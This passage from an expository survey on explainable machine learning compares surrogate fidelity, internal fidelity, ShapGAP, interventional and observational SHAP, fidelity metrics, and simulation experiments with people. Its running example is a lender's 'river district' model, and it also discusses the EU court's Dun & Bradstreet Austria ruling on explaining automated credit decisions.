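A rejected applicant might be given the explanation "applied at the river branch". In the old records, the box rejected everyone who applied there, so sufficiency is 100%. Of the 23 new applicants at that branch, the box rejected only the 18 who live in the district, so sufficiency is 78%. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recognition model, whose explanation might reasonably ignore marsupials if the model is used in North America, but not if it is used in Australia. An analyst may therefore have to measure faithfulness again whenever the system is used in a new place.

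They also define *consistency*, which is high when cases with the same explanation get the same output. They prove that SHAP is always perfectly consistent because its attributions add up to the output, but this is no evidence that the attributions are the right reasons.

An analyst can also raise a surrogate's fidelity without making it more complex, by having it cover fewer cases, as Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) show in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst also reports which cases the surrogate covers.

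Average fidelity can hide poor explanations for some people. If a surrogate matches the black-box model on 98% of 900 applicants from one group and 68% of 100 from another, its overall fidelity is still 95%. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found gaps in fidelity between groups for both local and global surrogates. For a neural network trained on hospital data, local explanations that used fewer features had larger gaps. The group with the worst explanations wasn't always the minority.

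### Comparing the reasons directly

Fidelity measures only how well the surrogate's outputs match the black box's, however carefully the analyst chooses the cases. Internal fidelity also requires the surrogate to use the inputs as the black box does. This is harder to measure because nobody can see how the black box uses them. The usual workaround is to apply the same explanation method to both models and compare the results.

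*Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values* (Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris, 2019) proposed a measure called Top j Similarity. As *Unifying VXAI* describes it, the analyst lists the features with the largest attributions in each model and calculates the lists' average overlap across cases. The overlap depends on the length of the lists. If the lender's applications contain only the district and the branch, it is 0% for the top feature and 100% for the top two.

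*Unifying VXAI* also mentions comparing *counterfactuals*, which are changed versions of a case that get a different decision. The black box would accept the rejected applicant if she moved out of the district, whereas the surrogate would accept her if she applied at another branch.

Mariotti, Sivaprasad and Alonso Moral (2023), in *Beyond Prediction Similarity*, introduced a measure that uses the size of the attributions as well:

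ShapGAP = (1/n) · Σ d(S_b(x), S_g(x))

S_b(x) is the list of SHAP attributions for the black box's output on case x, S_g(x) is the same list for the surrogate, and d is the distance between the two. A ShapGAP of 0 means that the attributions are identical. Mariotti and colleagues offer two distances. One is the ordinary straight-line distance. The other is the cosine distance, which ignores the overall size of the attributions and compares only their proportions and signs:

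cosine distance = 1 − (S_b · S_g) / (‖S_b‖ · ‖S_g‖)

In the river-district example, the average rejection rate is 0.3, so when the box rejects a district resident, the SHAP attributions must add up to the remaining 0.7. SHAP assigns all of it to the district for the box and to the branch for the surrogate. The straight-line distance between the two sets of attributions is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or 0.99. For an accepted applicant, the attributions are −0.3 instead of 0.7, and the distance is 0.42. The average distance over all 100 people is 0.59, and the cosine distance is 1 for each person. ShapGAP therefore detects that the two models rely on different features, even though the surrogate has 100% fidelity.

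But this depends on how SHAP fills in a missing feature. The calculation above treats the district and the branch as independent. If SHAP uses only combinations that occur in the records, knowing the branch is as good as knowing the district. SHAP then splits the 0.7 equally between them, at 0.35 each, for both models, so ShapGAP is 0 and does not detect the false reason.

Mariotti and colleagues tested ShapGAP on 569 breast cancer cases and 1,000 German credit records, using small decision trees and logistic regressions as surrogates. On both datasets, logistic regression was more accurate than the trees and matched the black box's outputs more often, but its ShapGAP was much larger. Someone choosing by fidelity would therefore take the logistic regression rather than the tree that ShapGAP favors. Mariotti and colleagues think this choice would be dangerous, because a doctor who receives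 the right diagnosis with the wrong rationale may concentrate on the wrong symptoms or tests.

The result is suggestive, but it could have other causes. The black box for the credit data was a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, so a tree may resemble it more closely for that reason alone. The software also calculates SHAP differently for trees and for linear models. If one calculation gives probabilities and the other gives log-odds, the straight-line distance will be large even when the models weigh the features alike, though the cosine distance is less sensitive to this. On the credit data, the logistic regression was about as accurate as the forest, so Rudin would question keeping the forest.

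Engineers sometimes can't compare a surrogate's explanation with one from the original model. They build surrogates of slow computer simulations to save time, and *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that accuracy can't show whether a surrogate's explanation reflects the simulator or the surrogate's own quirks. The paper compares models by how similarly SHAP ranks their features. But SHAP needs thousands of runs for each case, too many for a slow simulator, so engineers can't get the simulator's own attributions.

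Another approach is to plant a feature with a known effect. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (2025) did this with a price feature, after checking separately that the surrogate's forecasts matched the original's. The surrogate's SHAP attributions for price correlated at 0.961 with the planted effect. This is a good result, but correlation ignores differences in scale, and the test covered only one planted feature. A feature that always moved together with another would be a harder test.

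### Tests on models with known reasons

Comparisons based on SHAP assume that SHAP describes the black box correctly. Researchers can check this on transparent models, whose workings they can read. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) used models that add up separate terms, so each term's exact contribution to a prediction is known.

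Some terms combined two or more features, while the explanation methods gave each feature its own number. For these terms, Carmichael and Scheirer compared the term's contribution with the sum of its features' numbers. This comparison is lenient, because it doesn't penalize a method for dividing the credit wrongly among the features in a term.

They ran five methods on 2,000 artificial formulas. SHAP did best, but every method got worse as they added features and combinations of features. LIME's average is hard to interpret because LIME produced no explanations for many of the formulas and succeeded mostly on the simpler ones. They also trained additive models and neural networks with an additive structure on real data. The table shows the average cosine distance from the true contributions for three of the methods. A distance of 0 is perfect, and 1 means the explanation and the true contributions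 have nothing in common.

| Data | Model | LIME | Partial dependence | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive model | 0.709 | 0.340 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS | Additive model | 0.781 | 0.821 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.328 | 0.001 |
| FICO credit | Additive model | 0.949 | 0.795 | 0.003 |
| FICO credit | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.761 | 0.001 |
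| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.660 | 0.049 |

SHAP's scores look almost perfect, but high scores are nearly guaranteed when a model simply adds up one curve per feature. In such a model, a feature's SHAP attribution is its curve's value minus the curve's average, provided SHAP treats the features as independent. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before comparing, so the attribution should match the curve's value. The test is informative about SHAP only where features interact.

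LIME's scores may be unfairly bad. Suppose a model's predicted risk of default falls as income rises to $40,000 and then levels off. For an applicant who earns $80,000, income has lowered the predicted risk a good deal, but a small change in income would make no difference. LIME estimates the effect of small changes, so it gives income a weight near zero. Carmichael and Scheirer count this as an error, though the weight correctly describes the effect of a small change.

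Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether methods whose contributions added up to better predictions gave more faithful contributions. The rank correlation between prediction quality and faithfulness ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 across the seven models in the table. These figures are rough because each model had only four or five methods to rank, but they fit the river-district example, in which perfect predictions came with the wrong feature. Carmichael and Scheirer add that ordinary neural networks combine features more than their test models do, so a method that does poorly on the test models should not be expected to do well on a real black box.

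For a real black box, researchers often measure how faithful an attribution is by altering the input. If an explanation rates certain pixels of a photograph as highly important, blanking them out should change the output a lot. Researchers call these tests fidelity metrics, although the tests aim at internal fidelity, since they check how the model uses its inputs. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four of these metrics on explanations already known to be right.

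The researchers trained decision trees on 50,000 artificial images of circles, squares and crosses. Each test in a tree uses one pixel, so the pixels tested on an image's path through the tree determine its output. The researchers weighted each of these pixels by how well its test had sorted the training images, and treated the result as a perfect explanation. They then scored the explanations for 2,000 other images, and repeated the experiment with textured backgrounds instead of black ones.

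| Metric | Perfect score | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

The explanations didn't get a perfect score on any of the metrics, and on the same images they scored 0.79 on one and 0.22 on another. Three of the four scores got much worse when the images had textured backgrounds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame the altered images. Blacking out part of a textured picture produces an image unlike any in the training data, and the model's output for it may mean very little. They conclude that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

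Some of the shortfall may come from the explanations. The tree certainly used the pixels on the path, but the importance of each pixel is a matter of definition. A test can sort the training images well even if changing its pixel in one particular image barely moves the output. The metrics look for large changes in the output, so they could mark down a correct list of pixels because of the numbers attached to it. This can't easily explain why the scores fell with textured backgrounds, since Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculated importance in the same way both times. (Researchers can avoid the need for a perfect explanation by deliberately damaging one and seeing whether its score falls.)

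An analyst who suspects that a lender's black-box model uses the district can test this directly by changing the district on many applications and checking whether the model's outputs change. For now, this is a better test than a general score for internal fidelity.

### The reasons a customer is owed

People who contest a decision need the reasons that produced it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company has to tell them. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy.

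The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to say more. The information it gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the real assessment, and asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

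The Court of Justice ruled that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The court reasoned that people subject to such decisions are entitled to express their view and contest the result, and they can't do this properly without understanding the reasons for it. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't comply by sending a complex formula or a description of every step.

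The judgment's standard applies easily to surrogates, though the judgment isn't about them. It requires a company to simplify, which fits Sullivan's and Fleisher's defence of imperfect explanations, but doesn't let it describe a procedure it never applied. The "equal weighting" account seems to have failed even the most basic test, agreement with the real result, because it accompanied a good rating for a customer whom the real assessment had rated badly. The court said that if the two results did differ, the company must explain how it reached the real one.

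A surrogate that also rated CK badly would pass that crude test but could still rely on the wrong data. In the river-district example, the surrogate correctly predicts every decision in the records. But a district resident who trusted its explanation would argue that her choice of branch has nothing to do with repaying a loan. She would miss what may be a much stronger complaint, that the lender rejected her because of where she lives.

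The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender can check an explanation this way, as long as it runs the changed application through the box and not the surrogate. The surrogate would accept the district resident if she applied at another branch, but the box would still reject her. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore et al., 2021) includes a similar measure for local explanations, called *prescriptivity*, which is how well an explanation works as a recipe for changing the decision. Changing one item at a time can still miss something, as it would for the earlier applicant with high debts, a new job and the wrong district.

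Even if the equal-weighting formula predicted payment more accurately than the company's real assessment, it would not explain why the operator turned CK down, just as a list of rules that predicts accurately does not explain a defendant's COMPAS score. CK might still cite the formula's forecast as evidence that the refusal was a mistake.

She also needs some assurance that the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company disclose the formula, the value it assigned to CK for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Anyone with the list could then test the formula's fidelity by checking whether it reproduces the scores. If a company objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the material to the supervisory authority or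 a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An authority that only checks past scores could still miss a false reason like the river-district one. To catch it, the authority would have to make the company run new cases in which the suspected features differ.

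## Explaining the model and explaining the world

CK wanted to know how a company's model had treated her. An economist who trains a neural network on a lender's past loans may instead want to find out what makes people default. The network is only a means to that end, so if it has a quirk that reflects nothing about borrowers, she would prefer an explanation that leaves the quirk out. The case for judging explanations by accuracy is strongest here, because she wants to understand the outcome.

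The economist still has to learn about borrowers through the network, so she can go wrong in two places. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish *predictive accuracy*, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, from *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well the explanation captures the relationships the model has learned. The first is the accuracy of the black box, which researchers can measure on held-out cases. The second includes both fidelity and internal fidelity. Murdoch and colleagues want researchers to aim for both kinds of accuracy. If the network is bad, a faithful explanation tells the economist about the network's mistakes. An unfaithful explanation may tell her nothing true about the network or the borrowers, even if the network is good.

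They accept that the balance shifts with the purpose, and that descriptive accuracy can matter more in a fairness audit. They also warn that average accuracy isn't enough, because a network may do much worse on one class of cases than on the rest. And they warn against interpreting a network that changes dramatically when retrained on a slightly smaller sample. *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations* (2020) applies a similar test to the explanation, and divides descriptive accuracy into trueness and stability. An explanation method that is right on average but gives a different answer on every run has trueness but lacks stability.

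A surrogate's accuracy on real outcomes is different from both of Murdoch's accuracies. It depends both on how well the network predicts those outcomes and on how well the surrogate describes the network, so a bad score doesn't show which step failed. A good score can also result from two errors that cancel. If the network overrates the risk of self-employed borrowers and the surrogate leaves out self-employment, the surrogate may forecast well while misdescribing the network.

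### When the most faithful surrogate is also the most accurate

How much the choice of score matters to the economist depends on how good her network is, and for squared error the relation can be stated exactly. For each combination of features x, let m(x) be the average outcome among all borrowers with those features. If 30% of borrowers with a certain record default, m is 0.3 for that record. No forecast from the same features has a lower average squared error than m, so training a network to minimise squared error is an attempt to learn m.

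For any surrogate g,

E[(y − g)²] = E[(y − m)²] + E[(m − g)²]

where E is the average over all cases. To derive this, write y − g as (y − m) + (m − g) and square it. The result is the two squares above plus a cross term, 2E[(y − m)(m − g)]. Among borrowers with the same features, m − g is a fixed number and y − m averages zero, so the cross term vanishes.

Suppose the surrogate gives a risk of 0.4 to the people with that record. Its squared error is 0.36 for the 30% who default and 0.16 for the 70% who repay, which averages 0.22. Of this, 0.21 is the error of m, and the remaining 0.01 is the squared gap between the surrogate's 0.4 and m's 0.3.

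The first term is the same for every surrogate, since it measures variation in the outcome that can't be predicted from the features. The most accurate surrogate is therefore the one closest to m. If the black box matches m exactly, the second term is the average squared gap between the surrogate and the box. So within any fixed class of surrogates, such as all linear formulas or all trees with ten tests, the most faithful one is also the most accurate. The most faithful and most accurate surrogates can differ only because of the box's error, meaning its distance from m.

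If the box has only a small error, choosing a surrogate by fidelity can add only a limited amount of error. When the box is a distance d from m, measured as the square root of the average squared gap, switching the target from one to the other changes any surrogate's distance by at most d. The most faithful surrogate is therefore at most 2d further from m than the surrogate in its class that is closest to m. If the lender's network is typically 3 percentage points off the true risk, choosing by fidelity adds at most 6 points to the surrogate's typical distance from the true risk, and usually much less.

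If the network is good, the economist might even prefer to choose between surrogates by their fidelity to it. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes, and when few outcomes are available, this noise may hide the difference between two surrogates. The network's outputs don't contain that noise. But if a surrogate predicts outcomes better than its black box by more than chance would explain, the black box can't have learned m, since no model using the same features predicts better than m.

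The relation holds only when the analyst computes both scores with squared error on the same realistic cases, so it doesn't cover fidelity on the invented applicants that LIME generates. When the models give only yes-or-no verdicts, the more faithful of two surrogates can be the less accurate one, even if the black box always gives the best possible verdict. This is because some disagreements with the box lose more correct answers than others. Suppose one surrogate disagrees with the box on ten cases where the box has a 55% chance of being right. On average, it gets one fewer case right than the box does. A second surrogate disagrees on only five cases, so it is more faithful, but the box has a 95% chance of being right on each, and the surrogate gets four and a half fewer right on average.

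### Eshbaugh's linear surrogates

Eshbaugh's experiments seem at first to show that fidelity is a poor guide to accuracy. On the insurance costs, his linear surrogate had a fidelity of 0.92 but a reported accuracy of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the costs.

The surrogate accuracy of 0.67 is almost certainly a mistake. *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy* (Eshbaugh, 2025), another version of *Faithful to What?*, gives the figure as 0.6659 in its discussion of the results, but its tables give 0.7835. The average over five runs is 0.7832, with very little variation. The 0.6659 is identical to the fidelity score for a different dataset, which covers concrete strength.

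The algebra also counts against it. When an analyst fits both lines by least squares to the same cases, the surrogate's extra error comes entirely from the part of the network's errors that is a linear function of the features. A drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would require that part to make up almost nine tenths of the network's squared error. Adding one linear correction to the network would then raise its accuracy from 0.87 to about 0.98. This is exact only on the cases used for fitting, but held-out cases shouldn't differ by much. Training would probably have made such a simple correction already.

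So the surrogate was as accurate as the formula fitted to the costs, and the supposed drop is no evidence that copying a network makes a formula worse. There is still a gap between a fidelity of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.78, and the squared-error relation shows where most of it comes from. If the network had learned m exactly, then

accuracy of the surrogate = accuracy of the network × fidelity of the surrogate

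with all three measured by R². The table compares this prediction with Eshbaugh's results. The artificial data follow the curve y = x·sin(x) plus some noise, for x between −4 and 4. The curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and useless.

| Data | Network accuracy | Surrogate fidelity | Product of the two | Surrogate accuracy | Direct linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
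| Insurance costs | .867 | .919 | .797 | .784 | .784 |
| Concrete strength | .859 | .666 | .572 | .582 | .594 |
| California house prices | .791 | .697 | .551 | .566 | .576 |
| Artificial curve | .976 | −.011 | −.010 | −.014 | −.008 |

The predictions are all within 0.015 of the results, so any errors the networks made contributed little to the gap between the two scores, though this doesn't prove that the networks had learned m. The surrogate's accuracy is lower than its fidelity mainly because costs vary for reasons neither model can predict, and this unpredictable variation lowers accuracy but not fidelity.

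Eshbaugh draws a stronger conclusion, that the nonlinear parts of the network that the surrogate misses "play an outsized role" in prediction, but the results don't support this. On the house prices, the surrogate misses about 30% of the variation in the network's outputs. If that part were as useful for prediction as its share of the variation suggests, losing it would lower R² by 0.24. The actual drop was 0.225. The drop was also slightly smaller than expected on the concrete data, and slightly larger on the insurance data (0.084 against 0.071).

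His main warning still holds, because a high fidelity score does not show whether the network is good. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.92 to a network with an accuracy of 0.10 would have an accuracy of roughly 0.09. The surrogate would be imitating the network well, so the fault would lie with the network, or with features that do little to predict the outcome.

The direct formula was at least as accurate as the surrogate on all four datasets, so a researcher who wanted only the best straight line gained nothing by training a network first. But the network was useful as a benchmark. On the concrete data, the direct formula had an accuracy of 0.59. That score alone could mean that concrete is unpredictable or that a straight line is the wrong shape. The network reached 0.86 with the same eight features, so the straight-line shape accounts for a good part of the shortfall.

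The relation breaks down in Eshbaugh's other experiment on California house prices, where the network trained only on the middle 80% of incomes.

| Areas tested | Surrogate's fidelity | Surrogate's typical error compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.199 higher |
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | 0.128 higher |
| Highest tenth | about 0.65 | 0.086 lower |

In the richest areas the surrogate was more accurate than the network, so the network was some distance from m there, as the algebra requires when the two scores conflict. The network was extrapolating, because its training data included no areas that rich. Fidelity did not reveal the error, because it compares the surrogate only with the network, and both can be wrong in the same direction.

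Fidelity was also a poor guide to accuracy in the poorest areas, where it fell by more than half even though the surrogate's disadvantage shrank. Part of that fall may come from how fidelity is measured. R² divides the surrogate's error by the variation in the network's outputs, so it can be low because the network predicts similar prices for all poor areas. An economist studying house prices in rich areas shouldn't conclude that the surrogate is right about them, since a straight line happened to extrapolate better than this network at the high end of the income range and did worse at the low end.

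### Which features get the credit

The economist probably wants to know which features matter, as well as to have good forecasts. A surrogate that matches the model's every output can still attribute those outputs to the wrong feature, as it did when everyone in the river district applied at the river branch. SHAP has the same difficulty when features are correlated, because its attributions then depend on how it fills in a missing feature.

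Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways of doing this. Suppose SHAP knows only the features in the set S, and b is the black box:

- *Interventional*: v(S) = E[b(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. SHAP fixes the known features and draws the others from the whole dataset, as if they were unrelated to the known ones.
- *Observational*: v(S) = E[b(X) | X_S = x_S]. SHAP draws the others only from cases whose known features have these values, so the usual correlations remain.

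The rest of the Shapley calculation is the same for both methods. For example, a model might compute x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where each feature averages zero. When all three features equal 1, the interventional attributions are 1, 2 and 3. The observational attributions are the same if the features are independent. But if x₂ and x₃ always have the same value, the observational method gives them 2.5 each.

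Both methods have a known fault. The interventional method runs the model on impossible cases, and the observational method can credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the second fault on health records from 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then included body mass index in the explanation, though the model didn't use it. The observational method gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with the model's features. They point out that this could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a sensitive feature through its correlates.

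Other researchers had argued that one method was right in general, or that having two methods was a serious problem for Shapley values. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between them depends on the purpose, and give an example of each.

The first example is a loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved, and so needs an explanation that is true to the model. The experiment used a logistic regression trained on Lending Club loans. It ranked each applicant's features by their attributions and changed up to ten features to the average value, one after another. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. The experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because this result was nearly certain in advance for a linear model. In such a model, a feature's interventional attribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from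 the average, which is exactly how much the model's score changes when that feature is reset to the average.

In the second example, a biologist wants to know which genes affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in patients and simulated the drug response by adding the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a *lasso*, a linear model whose training pushes most weights to zero. When several genes rise and fall together, a lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest, and the one it keeps may not affect the response. The observational method spreads the credit over the whole group. At each position in the ranked list, it had found more of the 40 true genes than the interventional method.

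The less faithful explanation, which credited genes that the lasso had given no weight, was better for the biologist. If gene A drives the response, gene B always varies with A, and the lasso uses only B, a faithful explanation would lead her to test only B. The observational method would give her both genes to test. She would still need the experiment to find out which one is the cause, because the method also credits genes that are merely correlated with a causal one.

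She could also keep the faithful method and change the model. Chen and colleagues trained an *elastic net*, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features, and explained it with the interventional method. This worked about as well as the observational explanation of the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the calculations for the observational method took six hours on a laptop. This solution fits Murdoch and colleagues' two requirements, because the biologist improves the model first and then describes it faithfully, rather than using the explanation to correct the model's mistakes.

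The observational method remains hard to apply. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that it requires estimating how the features depend on one another, which is difficult, and that the debate over when to use each kind of Shapley value was ongoing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

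A deeper reason to call the observational method true to the data is that its attributions depend only on the model's outputs for realistic cases. Two networks that agree on all realistic borrowers therefore get identical attributions, however differently they work. If the economist's network has learned m for those borrowers, its attributions are the ones m would get, and they describe borrowers rather than her particular network. The interventional attributions also depend on the outputs for unrealistic combinations, such as a teenager with a thirty-year credit history. The training data contain no such cases, so two equally accurate networks may give quite different outputs for them.

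### From a network to a finding about students

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that much of the dispute over explanation methods comes from confusing auditing a model with learning about the world. An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against facts or norms she already has. She may reasonably care how it treats impossible cases. A scientist wants to learn from the model, so she has to trust it, but she should do so only after several rounds of auditing and improvement.

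Their example is a researcher named Laura, who wants to know how students' language and mathematics skills are related. She has records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. A linear formula with one feature predicts that a student's mathematics grade rises by 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. She can read the answer directly off the formula. A neural network that uses all the features in the records cuts the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about students.

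Laura therefore starts from her question, which is what mathematics grade to expect from a student when she knows only the Portuguese grade. If the network has learned m, she can get the answer by averaging its predictions over the students who have that grade:

E[Y | Portuguese grade] = E[m(X) | Portuguese grade]

The average has to be taken over values of the other features that such students really have. Ordinary partial dependence would include the network's predictions for students who don't exist, such as top students with a Portuguese grade of 5. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that inference about the world generally needs the conditional versions of these methods, which fall on the observational side of Chen and colleagues' distinction.

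The resulting curve suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades only between about 8 and 17. The curve could be wrong for two reasons. The network differs from m, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *model error*, and Laura can average over only a limited number of students, which they call *estimation error*. In her case, most of the uncertainty came from the network. Below 8 and above 17, the confidence bands were wide enough that the true average could be far from the curve, so the flat ends may not be real. The bands for model error also assume that the learning algorithm would get m right on average over many training samples, and nobody can test that.

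Laura had the students' actual mathematics grades, so she could have averaged those and skipped the network. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a network mainly where features are easy to collect but outcomes are scarce, expensive or still in the future, and advise against it where a direct method is more reliable. For example, a lender may have thousands of current borrowers whose loans haven't matured. A network trained on old loans can estimate the likely outcomes, provided the current borrowers resemble the old ones.

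Even a perfect network wouldn't by itself show Laura whether tutoring in Portuguese raises mathematics grades, because students who do their homework may simply do well in both subjects. Accuracy on held-out students can't distinguish these possibilities, since a feature can predict grades very well without affecting them. But if the network has learned m and Laura has measured the right background features, so that nothing else links the two grades misleadingly, ordinary partial dependence does give the causal effect. She then wants to break the correlations that the conditional version preserves. The word "interventional" is misleading because an interventional SHAP value describes the effect of changing the model's input, which may differ from the effect of changing something in a student's life.

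### What business researchers infer from SHAP and LIME

Researchers often skip these steps. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business studies that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data, not just the model. Among the 56 studies in leading journals, the share was 16.1%. Some studies used SHAP to say which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests, and one recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary regression.

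Researchers drew this kind of inference in 42.5% of the studies, and some of their conclusions may well be true. To find out how often such inferences are wrong, Wang and colleagues generated 81 artificial datasets of 5,000 cases each, for which they knew the true formula. They varied the number of features, how strongly the features were correlated, and how many curved terms and interactions the formula contained. For each dataset, they tried several kinds of model, kept the best one and explained it.

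They scored the explanations on the two claims that the business studies usually made:

- *Direction alignment* checks whether an explanation is right about which way the outcome moves. They changed one feature slightly, held the others fixed, and counted how often the explanation and the true formula moved in the same direction. A score of 0.5 is about what guessing would give.
- *Strength alignment* checks the ranking of features by importance. It is the rank correlation between the explanation's ranking and the true one.

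On average both methods scored well, and SHAP did better than LIME on direction. But on the worst datasets, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment both fell to about 0.5, which for direction is close to chance. People with real data have no true formula to compare with, so they can't easily tell whether theirs is one of the bad cases.

The strength scores probably reflect the models more than they reflect SHAP. Wang and colleagues got the "true" ranking by applying SHAP to the true formula, so both rankings in the comparison come from SHAP. Apart from sampling noise, they can differ only because the trained model differs from the formula. This difference is again the model's own error, which can distort a ranking of features more than it distorts a forecast.

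SHAP's direction alignment was higher for more accurate models, rising by about 0.10 for every five points of test accuracy between 70% and 90%. But accuracy wasn't enough. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues took ten of the best models, all within three percentage points of one another, and used SHAP to rank the features for each model. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. These models belong to what Rudin calls the Rashomon set. She hoped to find a simple model in it, but a large Rashomon set is a problem for someone who reads one model as evidence about the world.

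Correlation between features did more harm than any other property of the data, as Chen and colleagues' example would suggest. When two features carry the same information, a model can use either one and make the same forecasts. Averaging SHAP's attributions over the ten models improved its direction scores but didn't remove the bad cases.

The disagreement between the ten models was useful as a warning. Wang and colleagues measured how similarly the models ranked the features and how often they made the same predictions. The table shows how each measure correlated with good alignment across the datasets.

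| Explanation | What the models agree on | Correlation with direction alignment | Correlation with strength alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature rankings | .33 | .79 |
| SHAP | Predictions | .34 | .09 |
| LIME | Feature rankings | .22 | .70 |
| LIME | Predictions | .13 | .02 |

Agreement between models on the ranking of features was a good sign that the ranking was right, though a weaker sign that the direction of each feature's effect was right. Agreement on predictions was almost useless for judging the ranking. Without knowing the true formula, a researcher can train several equally accurate models of different kinds, explain each one, and distrust any feature whose importance depends on the model.

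The check can't catch an error that all the models share. If the lender's records leave out job loss, and people who lose their jobs miss a credit card payment before they default on the loan, every good model will rely on the missed payment. Ten faithful explanations of ten accurate models will then all rank missed payments as most important. Wang and colleagues recommend using such explanations to propose hypotheses, then confirming them with other methods. Murdoch and colleagues likewise leave causal claims to causal analysis and experiments. Without using a black box, the economist might compare otherwise similar borrowers who did and didn't lose their jobs when a factory closed.

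## Judging explanations by whether they help someone predict the model

Neither fidelity nor accuracy measures whether people can understand an explanation. The 12,802 rules that Lal and Mithal extracted from their income network match it perfectly, but a person given those rules would be no better at predicting its next output. Some researchers therefore use a third standard, which is how well people can predict the black box's output after seeing an explanation. As with fidelity, predictions are compared with the black box's output rather than the actual outcome, but a person makes them instead of the explanation.

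### Foreseeing an output and foreseeing a change

Simulatability, the word for this ability, has also had a stricter meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) applies it to models that a person can work through by hand, from the inputs to the prediction, in a reasonable time. Many supposedly readable models don't meet this standard. A linear model with thousands of weights, or a very deep tree, may be harder to work through than a small neural network. Trees are an awkward case, because a tree with thousands of endpoints may need only a dozen tests for any one applicant. A loan officer could work out each decision without understanding the whole tree.

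In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed two experiments that apply the idea to explanations. In *forward simulation*, people see an explanation and a case and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the model's output and must say what would need to change in the case to get a different output.

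Predicting how a model's output would change if the input changed usually requires more understanding than predicting the output itself. If a lender's black box approves nine applications in ten, an officer who always guesses "approved" will be right 90% of the time. But he still can't tell a rejected applicant whether paying off a credit card would help, because he doesn't know what the output depends on.

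Doshi-Velez and Kim place these experiments between two other kinds of evaluation. The most demanding kind tests explanations on a real task, such as diagnosis by doctors. The least demanding involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as the length of a rule list. They think such stand-ins are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that they correspond to something useful.

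### Testing five methods on people

Simulation experiments are easy to get wrong. In the example of the hundred loans, the black box predicts correctly for 90 applicants, so someone who knew who would repay would match 90 of its outputs without understanding it. An explanation can also give away the answer. LIME's formula, for instance, estimates the black box's output for the case it explains.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. They chose cases so that the model was right on half of them, which means that guessing the truth scores only 50%. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples and predicted the model's output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and predicted the same new cases a second time. In the counterfactual test, people saw a case and the model's output, and predicted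 the output for an edited version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. (Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted people to come up with the edits themselves, which is harder to run on a large scale.)

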